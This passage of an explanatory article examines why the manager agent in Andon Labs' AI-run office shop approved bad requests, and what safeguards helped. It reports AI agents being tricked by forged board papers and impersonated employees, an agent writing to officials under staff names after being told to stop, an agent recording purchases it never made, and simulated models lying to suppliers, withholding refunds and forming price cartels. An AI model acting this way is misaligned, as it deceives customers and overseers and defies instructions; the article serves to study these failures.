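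Petersson hypothesized that as the agents' own messages fill the context window, both agents drift back towards the behaviour they learned in training. If he is right, the manager should have been strictest when its context was fresh and more lenient after a long conversation, whatever the merits of the requests. Clearing the context should have made it strict again.

The order of events in Backlund's account fits this explanation, and the overnight exchanges show that long conversations could change how the agents wrote. The obvious evidence would be the manager's approvals by time of day or length of conversation, but nobody has published them. Andon Labs also sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. If the manager received it, it was not enough to keep the manager strict. The manager would have been reflecting with hours of conversation with Claudius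 still in its context.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that can separate the effect of a crowded context from the effect of a colleague's opinions. Teams of ten identical small models answered difficult problems and revised their answers over three rounds. Some teams saw their colleagues' reasoning about the same problem. Others saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which filled the context without offering an opinion on their own problem. In a third arrangement, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The table gives the accuracy of each team's final vote.

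| Model and test | Own answer only | Unrelated reasoning | Colleagues' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

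In every row, the teams did worse with their colleagues' reasoning than with only their own answers, though the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. Unrelated text did serious damage in one case, lowering Ministral's accuracy in maths by 17 percentage points, and relevant text from colleagues lowered it by nearly 11 more. So a crowded context can hurt some models by itself, but colleagues' opinions did harm more consistently.

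On the maths problems, 83.5% of the Qwen agents in a team ended up with the same answer after reading one another's responses, compared with 73% when each worked alone. On the exam questions, a Qwen agent adopted the previous round's most popular answer 85.5% of the time.

The Qwen agents conformed quickly. Each adopted the most popular maths answer 73% of the time when it could see nine colleagues, and still did so 69% of the time when it could see only two. If Claudius and the manager behaved similarly, they could have reached a common view within a few messages.

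These models were much smaller than Claude, had no assigned roles and answered questions with known solutions. The experiment therefore resembles the merging of views that Backlund described, but it does not test the more specific part of Petersson's hypothesis, that the merged view will be a helpful assistant's. When Anthropic had two Claude models talk openly with each other, they ended up discussing cosmic unity, which is quite different from habitually granting store credit.

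### Did the manager hear only Claudius's side?

The shop's design suggests another explanation, though nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs has proposed it. If the manager based its decisions mainly on what Claudius told it about the customers, it could have approved bad requests without being lenient or confused. This is an inference, because how much else the manager could read is unknown.

Suppose the manager thinks a customer's story is true with probability p. Granting a deserved request earns the shop an amount g in future business, and granting an undeserved one costs it c. A manager that cares only about profit should approve if

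p × g > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c ÷ (g + c)

With invented values of $10 for g and $20 for c, the manager should approve any story that is more than 67% likely to be true. It had little reason to think its shopkeeper was passing on false stories, so most would seem likely enough to approve. A prompt that puts profit first would not change the decision, because on this evidence approval is the profitable choice.

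Backlund's examples fit this explanation, because the manager could not look up a customer's difficult situation in the accounts. The forged board papers in the newsroom also reached the manager through Claudius.

Missing information caused another problem at Andon Labs. Its connection to Slack gave the agents only users' names, so two people with the same name were nearly impossible to tell apart. Some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The human check on purchases kept any order from going through. A smarter or stricter agent would have had much the same trouble telling the false employee from the real one.

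The onion contract is the best evidence against this explanation. The manager itself wrote to the engineer and set the terms, so Claudius could not have misled it about them. A careful manager would also know that it was hearing only one side and could ask for an order number, a receipt or the customer's own words. No published exchange shows Seymour Cash asking for any of these.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested what authority adds when a manager can't easily check the work. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could send work back up to twice, and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The teams otherwise had the same roles, tools and models.

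Teams with a powerful manager wrote slightly worse reports. A panel of five models rated the usefulness of these reports 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for the other teams' reports, and also found them less clear. They contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and the teams used about 50% more text to produce them. First drafts were about equally good in both kinds of team, so the difference arose during revision.

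The researchers conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give feedback. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because the specifications were the only part of a report that could be checked against a record, and both kinds of team got nearly all of them right, which left little room for a manager to help. The workers in the experiment also gave in to the manager, which is the reverse of what happened in the shop. In both cases, the manager had the power to refuse but no reliable way of knowing when it should.

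### Trials that would separate the explanations

All four explanations could be true at once. One-sided reports and training to be helpful seem enough to produce the pattern Backlund described, since the manager received a sympathetic account it couldn't check and was inclined to say yes. The shared model better explains the onion contract, which neither agent questioned. The effect of hours of conversation has the least evidence, though it would be among the easiest to test.

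The explanations predict different results, so Andon Labs could test them by comparing the original manager with three others: one built on another company's model, one that sees the shop's ledger but not its chat, and one that starts each day with a cleared context.

| If the main cause was | Model from another company | Ledger but no chat | Context cleared daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared model | Fewer bad approvals | Little change | Little change |
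| Training to be helpful | Little change, if the other model had similar training | Some improvement, with nobody pleading | Little change |
| Hours of conversation | The same gradual softening | No softening | Strict each morning, softer by evening |
| One-sided reports | Little change | Fewer bad approvals where records settle the matter | Little change |

To judge the results, Andon Labs would need to plant requests whose merit it already knew, such as a refund for an order that never arrived and a matching one for an order that did. It could then compare how often each manager approved the sound and the unsound requests. Total approvals alone would make a manager that refused everything look good. If one manager approved 89% of unsound requests and another 70%, about 70 unsound requests per manager would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original manager probably handled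 about five requests a day, so the trial would take weeks.

If a manager from another company approved fewer bad requests, that could be because its model is stricter or more capable, rather than because it is different from the shopkeeper's. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies models that check answers about medical images, describes a way to separate these explanations. It considers only wrong answers and tests whether a model accepts its own more often than other models', after adjusting for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each model's errors are. In the shop, that would mean changing the model behind Claudius as well as the one behind the manager. Suppose a Claude manager approved 90% of bad requests from a Claude shopkeeper and 80% from another model, while a rival's manager approved 75% from both. The ten extra points for the Claude shopkeeper would be evidence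 of a shared blind spot, and the other five points of the gap between the managers would come from Claude's general leniency.

The manager with only the ledger would receive an order number and an amount, then check what the customer had paid and what had been delivered. It would rely on records instead of Claudius's account, but it would also no longer spend hours talking to Claudius, so either change could explain an improvement. To tell which, Andon Labs would need another manager with both the ledger and the chat. If that manager also stayed strict, the original had probably lacked information. If it found no grounds for a refund in the records but granted one after some pleading, more information would not have solved the problem.

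The daily reset would have to clear the manager's notes too, or the manager would read the previous day's exceptions every morning and might treat them as policy. The planted requests would also have to arrive at random times, because Anthropic's employees would soon notice if the manager became more generous towards evening and would save their worst requests for then.

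## What worked better than the manager?

Anthropic judged that requiring Claudius to look up a product's price and delivery time before quoting either helped more than the manager did. It also credited better research tools, firmer prompts and Clothius, the merchandise agent. People outside the conversation stopped some of the worst deals. Most of these measures gave Claudius information it lacked or blocked an action, whereas the manager mainly set targets and gave or refused approval. But nobody tested the measures separately, and they helped much less when customers tried to deceive the shop.

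### Research before a quote

Claudius could already search the web in phase one, and when employees asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. But it didn't reliably search before discussing money. According to Anthropic's first report, somebody offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. Looking up the price would have shown a possible profit of $85.

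In phase two, Anthropic prompted Claudius to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time whenever a customer requested a new product. For example, if a customer asked for a small tungsten cube, Claudius might find that it would cost the shop $90, including delivery, and take ten days to arrive.

| Step | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius estimates the cost and the wait | Guesses $60 and three days | Finds $90 and ten days on a supplier's site |
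| It adds 20% and quotes | $72, in three days | $108, in ten days |
| The customer accepts and the shop orders | The shop pays $90 | The shop pays $90 |
| Result | A loss of $18, and the cube is a week late | A profit of $18, and the cube is on time |

Anthropic found that the rule tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. In the example, the supplier is no slower than before, but the quoted wait grows from three days to ten because the estimate is more accurate. Fewer customers should then ask where their order is.

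Research would have raised the prices customers paid even if Claudius's guesses had been right on average. Suppose a cube costs the shop $90, and Claudius guesses $60, $90 or $120 equally often and adds 20%, quoting $72, $108 or $144. Customers who can buy the same cube elsewhere for $110 accept the first two quotes and reject the third. Over three requests, one at each quote, the shop loses $18 on the first, earns $18 on the second and breaks even overall. With research, it quotes $108 every time and earns $54. The average price paid rises from $90 to $108 with the same markup, because customers can no longer pick out the quotes that are too low.

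Anthropic summed this up as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters", since procedures give an organisation a memory of past mistakes. Claudius needed such a memory, having once abolished discount codes and brought them back within days. With a standing instruction to check the price, it does not have to remember last week's loss. Anthropic wrote that it was "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it describes doing so with a prompt, so Claudius could presumably still skip the check.

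### Visible costs and payment in advance

For goods already in the fridge, Claudius needed to know what the shop had paid, and the inventory system now always showed this. If a customer offered $60 for a cube that cost $90, Claudius no longer had to search its notes for the cost or rely on it being in its context window.

The display shows Claudius the lowest sensible price, which may be far from the best one. In phase one, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it continued after a customer pointed this out. Seeing the cost of each can would not have helped. The display also doesn't stop Claudius from selling at a loss, for example because a customer has told it a sad story.

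Payment links let Claudius collect the money for a special item before ordering it. Without one, the shop could buy an item for a customer who then changed their mind or never paid. The links may also have prevented Claudius from inventing another Venmo account, if the software fills in the payment details so that Claudius doesn't have to write them. But Claudius still sets the price. If a customer pays $72 in advance for the $90 cube, the shop still loses $18, so payment in advance works best when Claudius has researched the cost first.

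Customer records could help Claudius catch false claims of a promised discount, like the one that cost the shop $200. Claudius could now check its records for the promise, but a missing record would be evidence against the claim only if Claudius recorded every promise it made, and Anthropic has not said how consistently it did so.

### A colleague with separate work

Clothius took over merchandise. Petersson told Latent Space that merchandise was among the most common requests at the time, so Andon Labs made an agent to design it. Clothius had its own tools for placing an image on an object and ordering the result. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

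Claudius and Clothius could get a customer a T-shirt without having to agree on anything first, whereas the manager had to judge requests that Claudius was already arguing for. Clothius was also a Claude agent, so a second agent could be useful even when it ran the same kind of model.

Clothius made a decent profit on many products, but it could evidently misprice things too. It sold hats with the shop's own name very cheaply, and Anthropic is not entirely sure why. It made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, the product that had hurt the business most in phase one. This became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. The machine and the existing demand for merchandise explain part of Clothius's success. Anthropic never had Clothius review Claudius's decisions, so that success doesn't show that it would have made a better manager.

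### Firmer prompts

Firmer prompts curbed both the manager's night-time talk and Claudius's unwise discounts, though Anthropic has not published their wording.

The night-time talk was probably easier to change than the discounts, because no customer was trying to keep it going. A rule against discounts has to hold when people ask for them, and fewer employees were asking by the time the better prompts seemed to work on Claudius.

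These prompts also depended on staff noticing the problem first. Such a prompt corrects the two agents from outside and stays in force after the staff member leaves. The manager could send Claudius text every day, but it could not correct itself from outside, because it was part of the conversation that needed correcting.

### The Happy Hour

The most detailed published example of people correcting the shopkeeper is the end of the $1 "Happy Hour". Andon Labs' account doesn't mention a manager, so it can't show that people succeeded where a manager had failed.

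The agent itself had proposed selling $50 credits for $1, after a customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to pay now for something later. When another customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of the credits, the agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, a fair exchange. Ben told it to "do the math correctly", and it raised the amount to $50,000. It let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, correctly subtracted $13 for his other orders, confirmed that he had $48,987 left and congratulated him on a brilliant business move.

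These credits and the $1 Cybertruck remained in place until somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent then sent Andon Labs an "URGENT FINANCIAL ALERT" asking for guidance, which eventually led the agent to cancel orders from the sale.

As far as Andon Labs reports, the question gave the agent no new figures, only a reason to add up the costs. The manager's targets could also have addressed unprofitable sales, since one of Anthropic's examples was "zero transactions at a loss". But an agent can enthusiastically accept a weekly target without adding up the costs of a particular deal, and it is harder to answer a question about that deal without doing so.

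The agent's alarm was still partly wrong. It listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" and warned that the shop could go bankrupt without his investment, although he had paid with credit the shop had just given him. If the agent had acted on its own analysis, it might have tried hardest to keep Ben, the customer who had cost it the most money. Andon Labs does not say whether the agent cancelled his credit along with the orders.

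### Human checks and monitoring

The human check on purchases works even when the agent never notices a problem. A customer can spend days persuading Claudius that a Cybertruck costs $1, but a human still has to make the purchase. The same check stopped the $5 MacBooks. Andon Labs plans to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

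How much the check prevents depends on where the operators put it and whether the human says no. The newsroom's $80 limit on unapproved orders capped the loss from any one of them, but twelve orders at that limit would have used up $960 of the shop's $1,000. The check did not stop Claudius from buying the PlayStation, which it gave away, although Joanna Stern reports in her article, as republished by To Vima, that the newsroom returned it. The check covers only purchases, so it did not apply to the onion contract.

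Andon Labs' oversight agents add a weaker safeguard, because they often lack the context to verify a claim. Partly for that reason, a reasoning model later reviews longer sections of the history.

### Which mistakes would each measure stop?

The table shows how each measure would likely have affected the two Happy Hour deals if the shop had used it.

| Measure | Cybertruck for $1 | $50,000 of credit for $1,000 |
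|---|---|---|
| Research before a quote | Reveals the real price, if the agent does the research | No supplier's price to look up |
| Cost shown in the inventory | No effect, as the shop never stocked one | No effect |
| Payment link | Collects $1 | Collects $1,000 in money, so Ben can't pay with the credit |
| Human check on purchases | Stops the order | No effect until Ben orders something the shop has to buy |
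| Manager's 50% margin rule | Forbids the sale, if the agent obeys | Unclear, as credit has no purchase cost |
| Manager's approval | Depends on the manager's judgement | Depends on the manager's judgement |

Comparing the manager with the measures Anthropic credits is somewhat unfair to the manager. Those measures work best where somebody can look up the right answer or where the shop has to spend money. They do little about store credits or about refunds, which usually depend on whether a customer's complaint is justified. The manager therefore had to make many of the decisions that the other measures could not settle, and the concessions multiplied in refunds and credits.

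Andon Labs could also have capped the credit any one customer could hold and made the software refuse anything above the cap without a human's consent. Nobody has reported trying this. With a cap of $50, Mark would have got his credit and Ben would have got only one, without better judgement from the agent or its manager.

### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic ranked the changes by its own judgement. It placed the procedures "among the most impactful changes" but published no count of sales below cost or late deliveries before and after it introduced them. Among these changes, it published before-and-after counts only for the manager, which it ranked below others. Anthropic had the full logs and may well be right, but outsiders can't check the ranking.

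Anthropic did not try any of the measures alone. The research rule came with better research tools, which Anthropic said also "helped a lot", and so much else changed in the same months that it is impossible to tell from the profits how much each contributed. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs had explored different arrangements of agents "too little", and that its view that the manager and Claudius had not worked well together on the earlier models was mostly intuition.

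Anthropic named stronger prompts, better search tools and customer records as likely fixes in June 2025, before it could know how phase two would go. This makes the ranking more credible than if Anthropic had only explained the results afterwards, though the prediction also gave it a reason to want its own suggestions to succeed. Someone could answer part of the question without a new trial by using the existing logs to compare each price Claudius quoted with what the shop later paid for the item, before and after the rule began.

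The improvement was also mostly with honest customers. Anthropic wrote that Claudius had become much better at good-faith business, such as finding products, setting sensible prices and completing sales, but that its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for employees trying to trick it. The newsroom trial fits that description, since the journalists tested the phase two setup and everything in the machine still ended up free. Looking up prices does not help once the agents believe that a board has ordered them to give products away, and a human check on purchases does not protect stock already in the machine.

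## Do newer models make better managers?

Nobody has shown that newer models make better managers. By spring 2026, Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, were working together better on a newer model, but mainly because Claudius priced goods more sensibly and the manager had taken on other work. Andon Labs did not report that the manager had become better at refusing bad requests. In simulations, several newer Claude models lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed prices, so a future manager might be too harsh.

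### The pair in 2026

Latent Space published its interview with Andon Labs' founders on 4 June 2026 but probably recorded it around 18 April. In the interview, Petersson said he thought the company's Stockholm café had opened that day, and Business Today (2026) reports that the café's agent went live on 18 April.

Backlund said the pair now ran on the latest Sonnet model, presumably Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Petersson mentioned later. The two agents had divided the work "quite nicely". Seymour Cash ran new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius handled the daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding quotes that were too low, so the shop needed a manager to police it less. Backlund did not make clear whether Andon Labs assigned these roles or the agents settled into them.

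The new arrangement resembles the one with Clothius, which also did well with a job of its own. But it shows little about the manager's judgement, because the same manager looks better when the shopkeeper sends fewer unsound requests. Suppose 40 of every 100 lenient requests are unsound and the manager approves 89% of requests regardless of merit, so that it approves about 36 unsound ones. If a newer Claudius sends only ten unsound requests per 100, the manager approves about nine of them, although it is no better at telling sound requests from unsound ones.

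Backlund gave no figures. Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic appears to have repeated the 2025 count, in which the manager approved about eight lenient requests for each one it denied and refunds tripled. The model and the division of work had both changed, so it is also unclear how much each helped.

### The order Claudius read too late

Unlike in phase two, the agents could now operate a computer to buy goods from sites like Amazon. Backlund told Latent Space about a discussion the two agents had, a couple of weeks before the interview, over who should buy an item. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy the item, said that it had full control of the situation, and ordered Claudius to step away.

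Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time. It bought the item and announced the purchase directly below the manager's order. The manager answered that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job later. Petersson said he and Backlund had expected the manager to fire Claudius.

If Claudius's software fetched new Slack messages only between tasks, an order sent during the checkout would have stayed unread until the purchase was complete. Backlund did not describe the software, but this would produce the sequence he recalled.

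In 2025 the manager failed mostly by being too lenient. This time it clearly refused, but the refusal had no effect because Claudius had not seen it. A stricter prompt or a manager built on another company's model would not have helped, because Claudius would have read the manager's orders just as late. Andon Labs could instead let only one agent at a time reserve a purchase, or have the payment tool check for new messages right before it pays.

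The manager also seems to have misjudged what happened, since it accused Claudius of disobeying an order Claudius had not read. Backlund didn't explain whether Claudius had read the orders on the two earlier occasions. If it had read and ignored them, it was less obedient than the operations agents of summer 2025, when Andon Labs saw none try to sidestep its CEO. If those messages also arrived too late, the manager was treating a software problem as misconduct.

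The manager's 2025 rule that it must approve all financial decisions would have prevented the mix-up if it was still in force and Claudius had waited for an answer before starting the checkout. Backlund did not mention the rule or say whether a human still looked at such purchases.

### Lead agents in the store and the café

Andon Labs has used a similar hierarchy in larger businesses. According to Lichtenberg, its store in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm each have a lead agent that acts as a "mechanical CEO", with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

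Lichtenberg does not say whether the lead agents check or correct the others' work, and no published account describes them doing so. The lead agents made most of the documented mistakes.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs Andon Market, with two full-time workers whom Andon Labs formally employs. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna lost track of its scheduling tools and began to manage everything in its own text files, which became a mess. It closed the shop at weekends, saying this gave the team a break, and people who tried to visit found it closed. When Luna checked the tools, it found that it had scheduled people to work those weekends.

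The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first week of stocking up. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

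A procurement sub-agent may have placed some of these orders, but if so, Mona failed to stop them. Either way, the baristas were the ones who noticed.

Mona also disobeyed a plain instruction. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it thought officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. Better-timed messages would not have prevented this, because Mona had already received the instruction.

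Vendo, the agent that Fortune's staff tested, recorded purchases it had not made, a mistake that a lead agent could easily miss. It had dozens of requests at once and lost track of several orders. The night before the conference, it rushed to order everything, and the goods arrived barely in time. A manager that read only Vendo's notes would have thought the items were on their way, but a list of payments would have shown that they weren't.

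### Lies, withheld refunds and cartels

Andon Labs found the opposite of generosity in Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of its simulated vending business. Each model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines at the same location. They share suppliers, can see one another's stock, and can email one another.

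Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended the single-player year with about $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, Inc. reports. In one case it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never paid it. In its reasoning, which the founders discussed with Latent Space, it weighed honesty and the risk of bad reviews against the cost of the refund and the time more emails would take. According to Claude World, the model's review of the year listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after telling the company that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had ordered from competitors.

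In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that bottled water rose to $3, and that the model steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

The Sonnet line, which the shop used, changed in the same direction. Sonnet 4.5, the shop's model in late 2025, turned down collusion in the simulation, reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more" (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Petersson named Sonnet 4.6, probably the pair's model in April, among the models that repeatedly behaved badly.

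The models that followed did not get steadily worse.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Made a rival dependent on it for supplies, threatened to cut them off and dictated the rival's prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less often, with no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and started price cartels |
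| Claude Opus 5 | July | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds |

The Mythos Preview findings come from Anthropic's system card, which called the model substantially more aggressive, as the hosts and founders recounted on the podcast. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. It also reports that in other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. The sample is small, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels.

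Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 at one point called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". However, it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

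Opus 4.8 behaved better but had poor business sense. Andon Labs found that it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic's system card for the model also reports that it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's added safeguards closed that gap in practice. A newer model is therefore not necessarily harder to fool, and a manager that fixes prices with rivals could still be deceived by forged board minutes.

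The summary of Opus 5's conduct comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model averaged a balance of $11,182, a record for the single-player test. In the Arena round of 24 July it finished with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese digest TechFeed. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That can be consistent with its conduct in the vending test, since a model may deceive rarely across Anthropic's tests but more often when it is scored on its bank balance.

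Petersson said in April that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never behaved this way. The July round makes that contrast less clear. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

The models often suspected that the customers were not real, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason to skip a payment. Backlund said models behaved even worse when Andon Labs told them they were in a simulation. According to AI Engineer (2026), Petersson is therefore unsure whether the test shows how an agent treats customers or only how it acts when it believes nobody can get hurt. Partly for this reason, Andon Labs also runs real businesses.

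### Could the manager approve harshness instead?

This is conjecture, because nobody has reported Seymour Cash withholding money that the shop owed, but the conditions for it may exist. In 2025 the manager's prompt put profit first, while the model's training to be helpful probably pushed it towards generosity. If a newer model is more willing to treat customers badly for money, that tendency and the prompt would both push it towards withholding money. Andon Labs has found that models became aggressive when told to prioritise only profit, but not when told that only their ethics counted.

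Claudius would run on the same model as the manager, so it might propose refusing a refund for the same reason the manager would approve the refusal. Suppose 30 customers each ask for $20 back, and 20 of them never received their goods. If the two agents refuse everyone, the shop keeps $600, including $400 it owes those 20 customers. A count like Anthropic's would show 30 denials and no refunds, which would look like a great improvement on 2025.

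There are reasons to doubt this would happen in the office shop. Its customers are real and can complain to Andon Labs' staff, and Backlund mentioned no such problem when he described the pair in April. A price cartel would also need rival shops to join it. Misconduct over refunds or in negotiations with suppliers would be easier.

A manager would also find a withheld refund harder to spot than an unwise discount. When Opus 4.6 promised the customer $3.50, its email looked fair, and the dishonesty was visible only in the model's reasoning and the missing payment. If Claudius did the same, a manager that read only its messages to customers would think it had paid the refund. Andon Labs could catch this without relying on either agent by having software compare every promised refund with the payment records and report any still unpaid after a few days.
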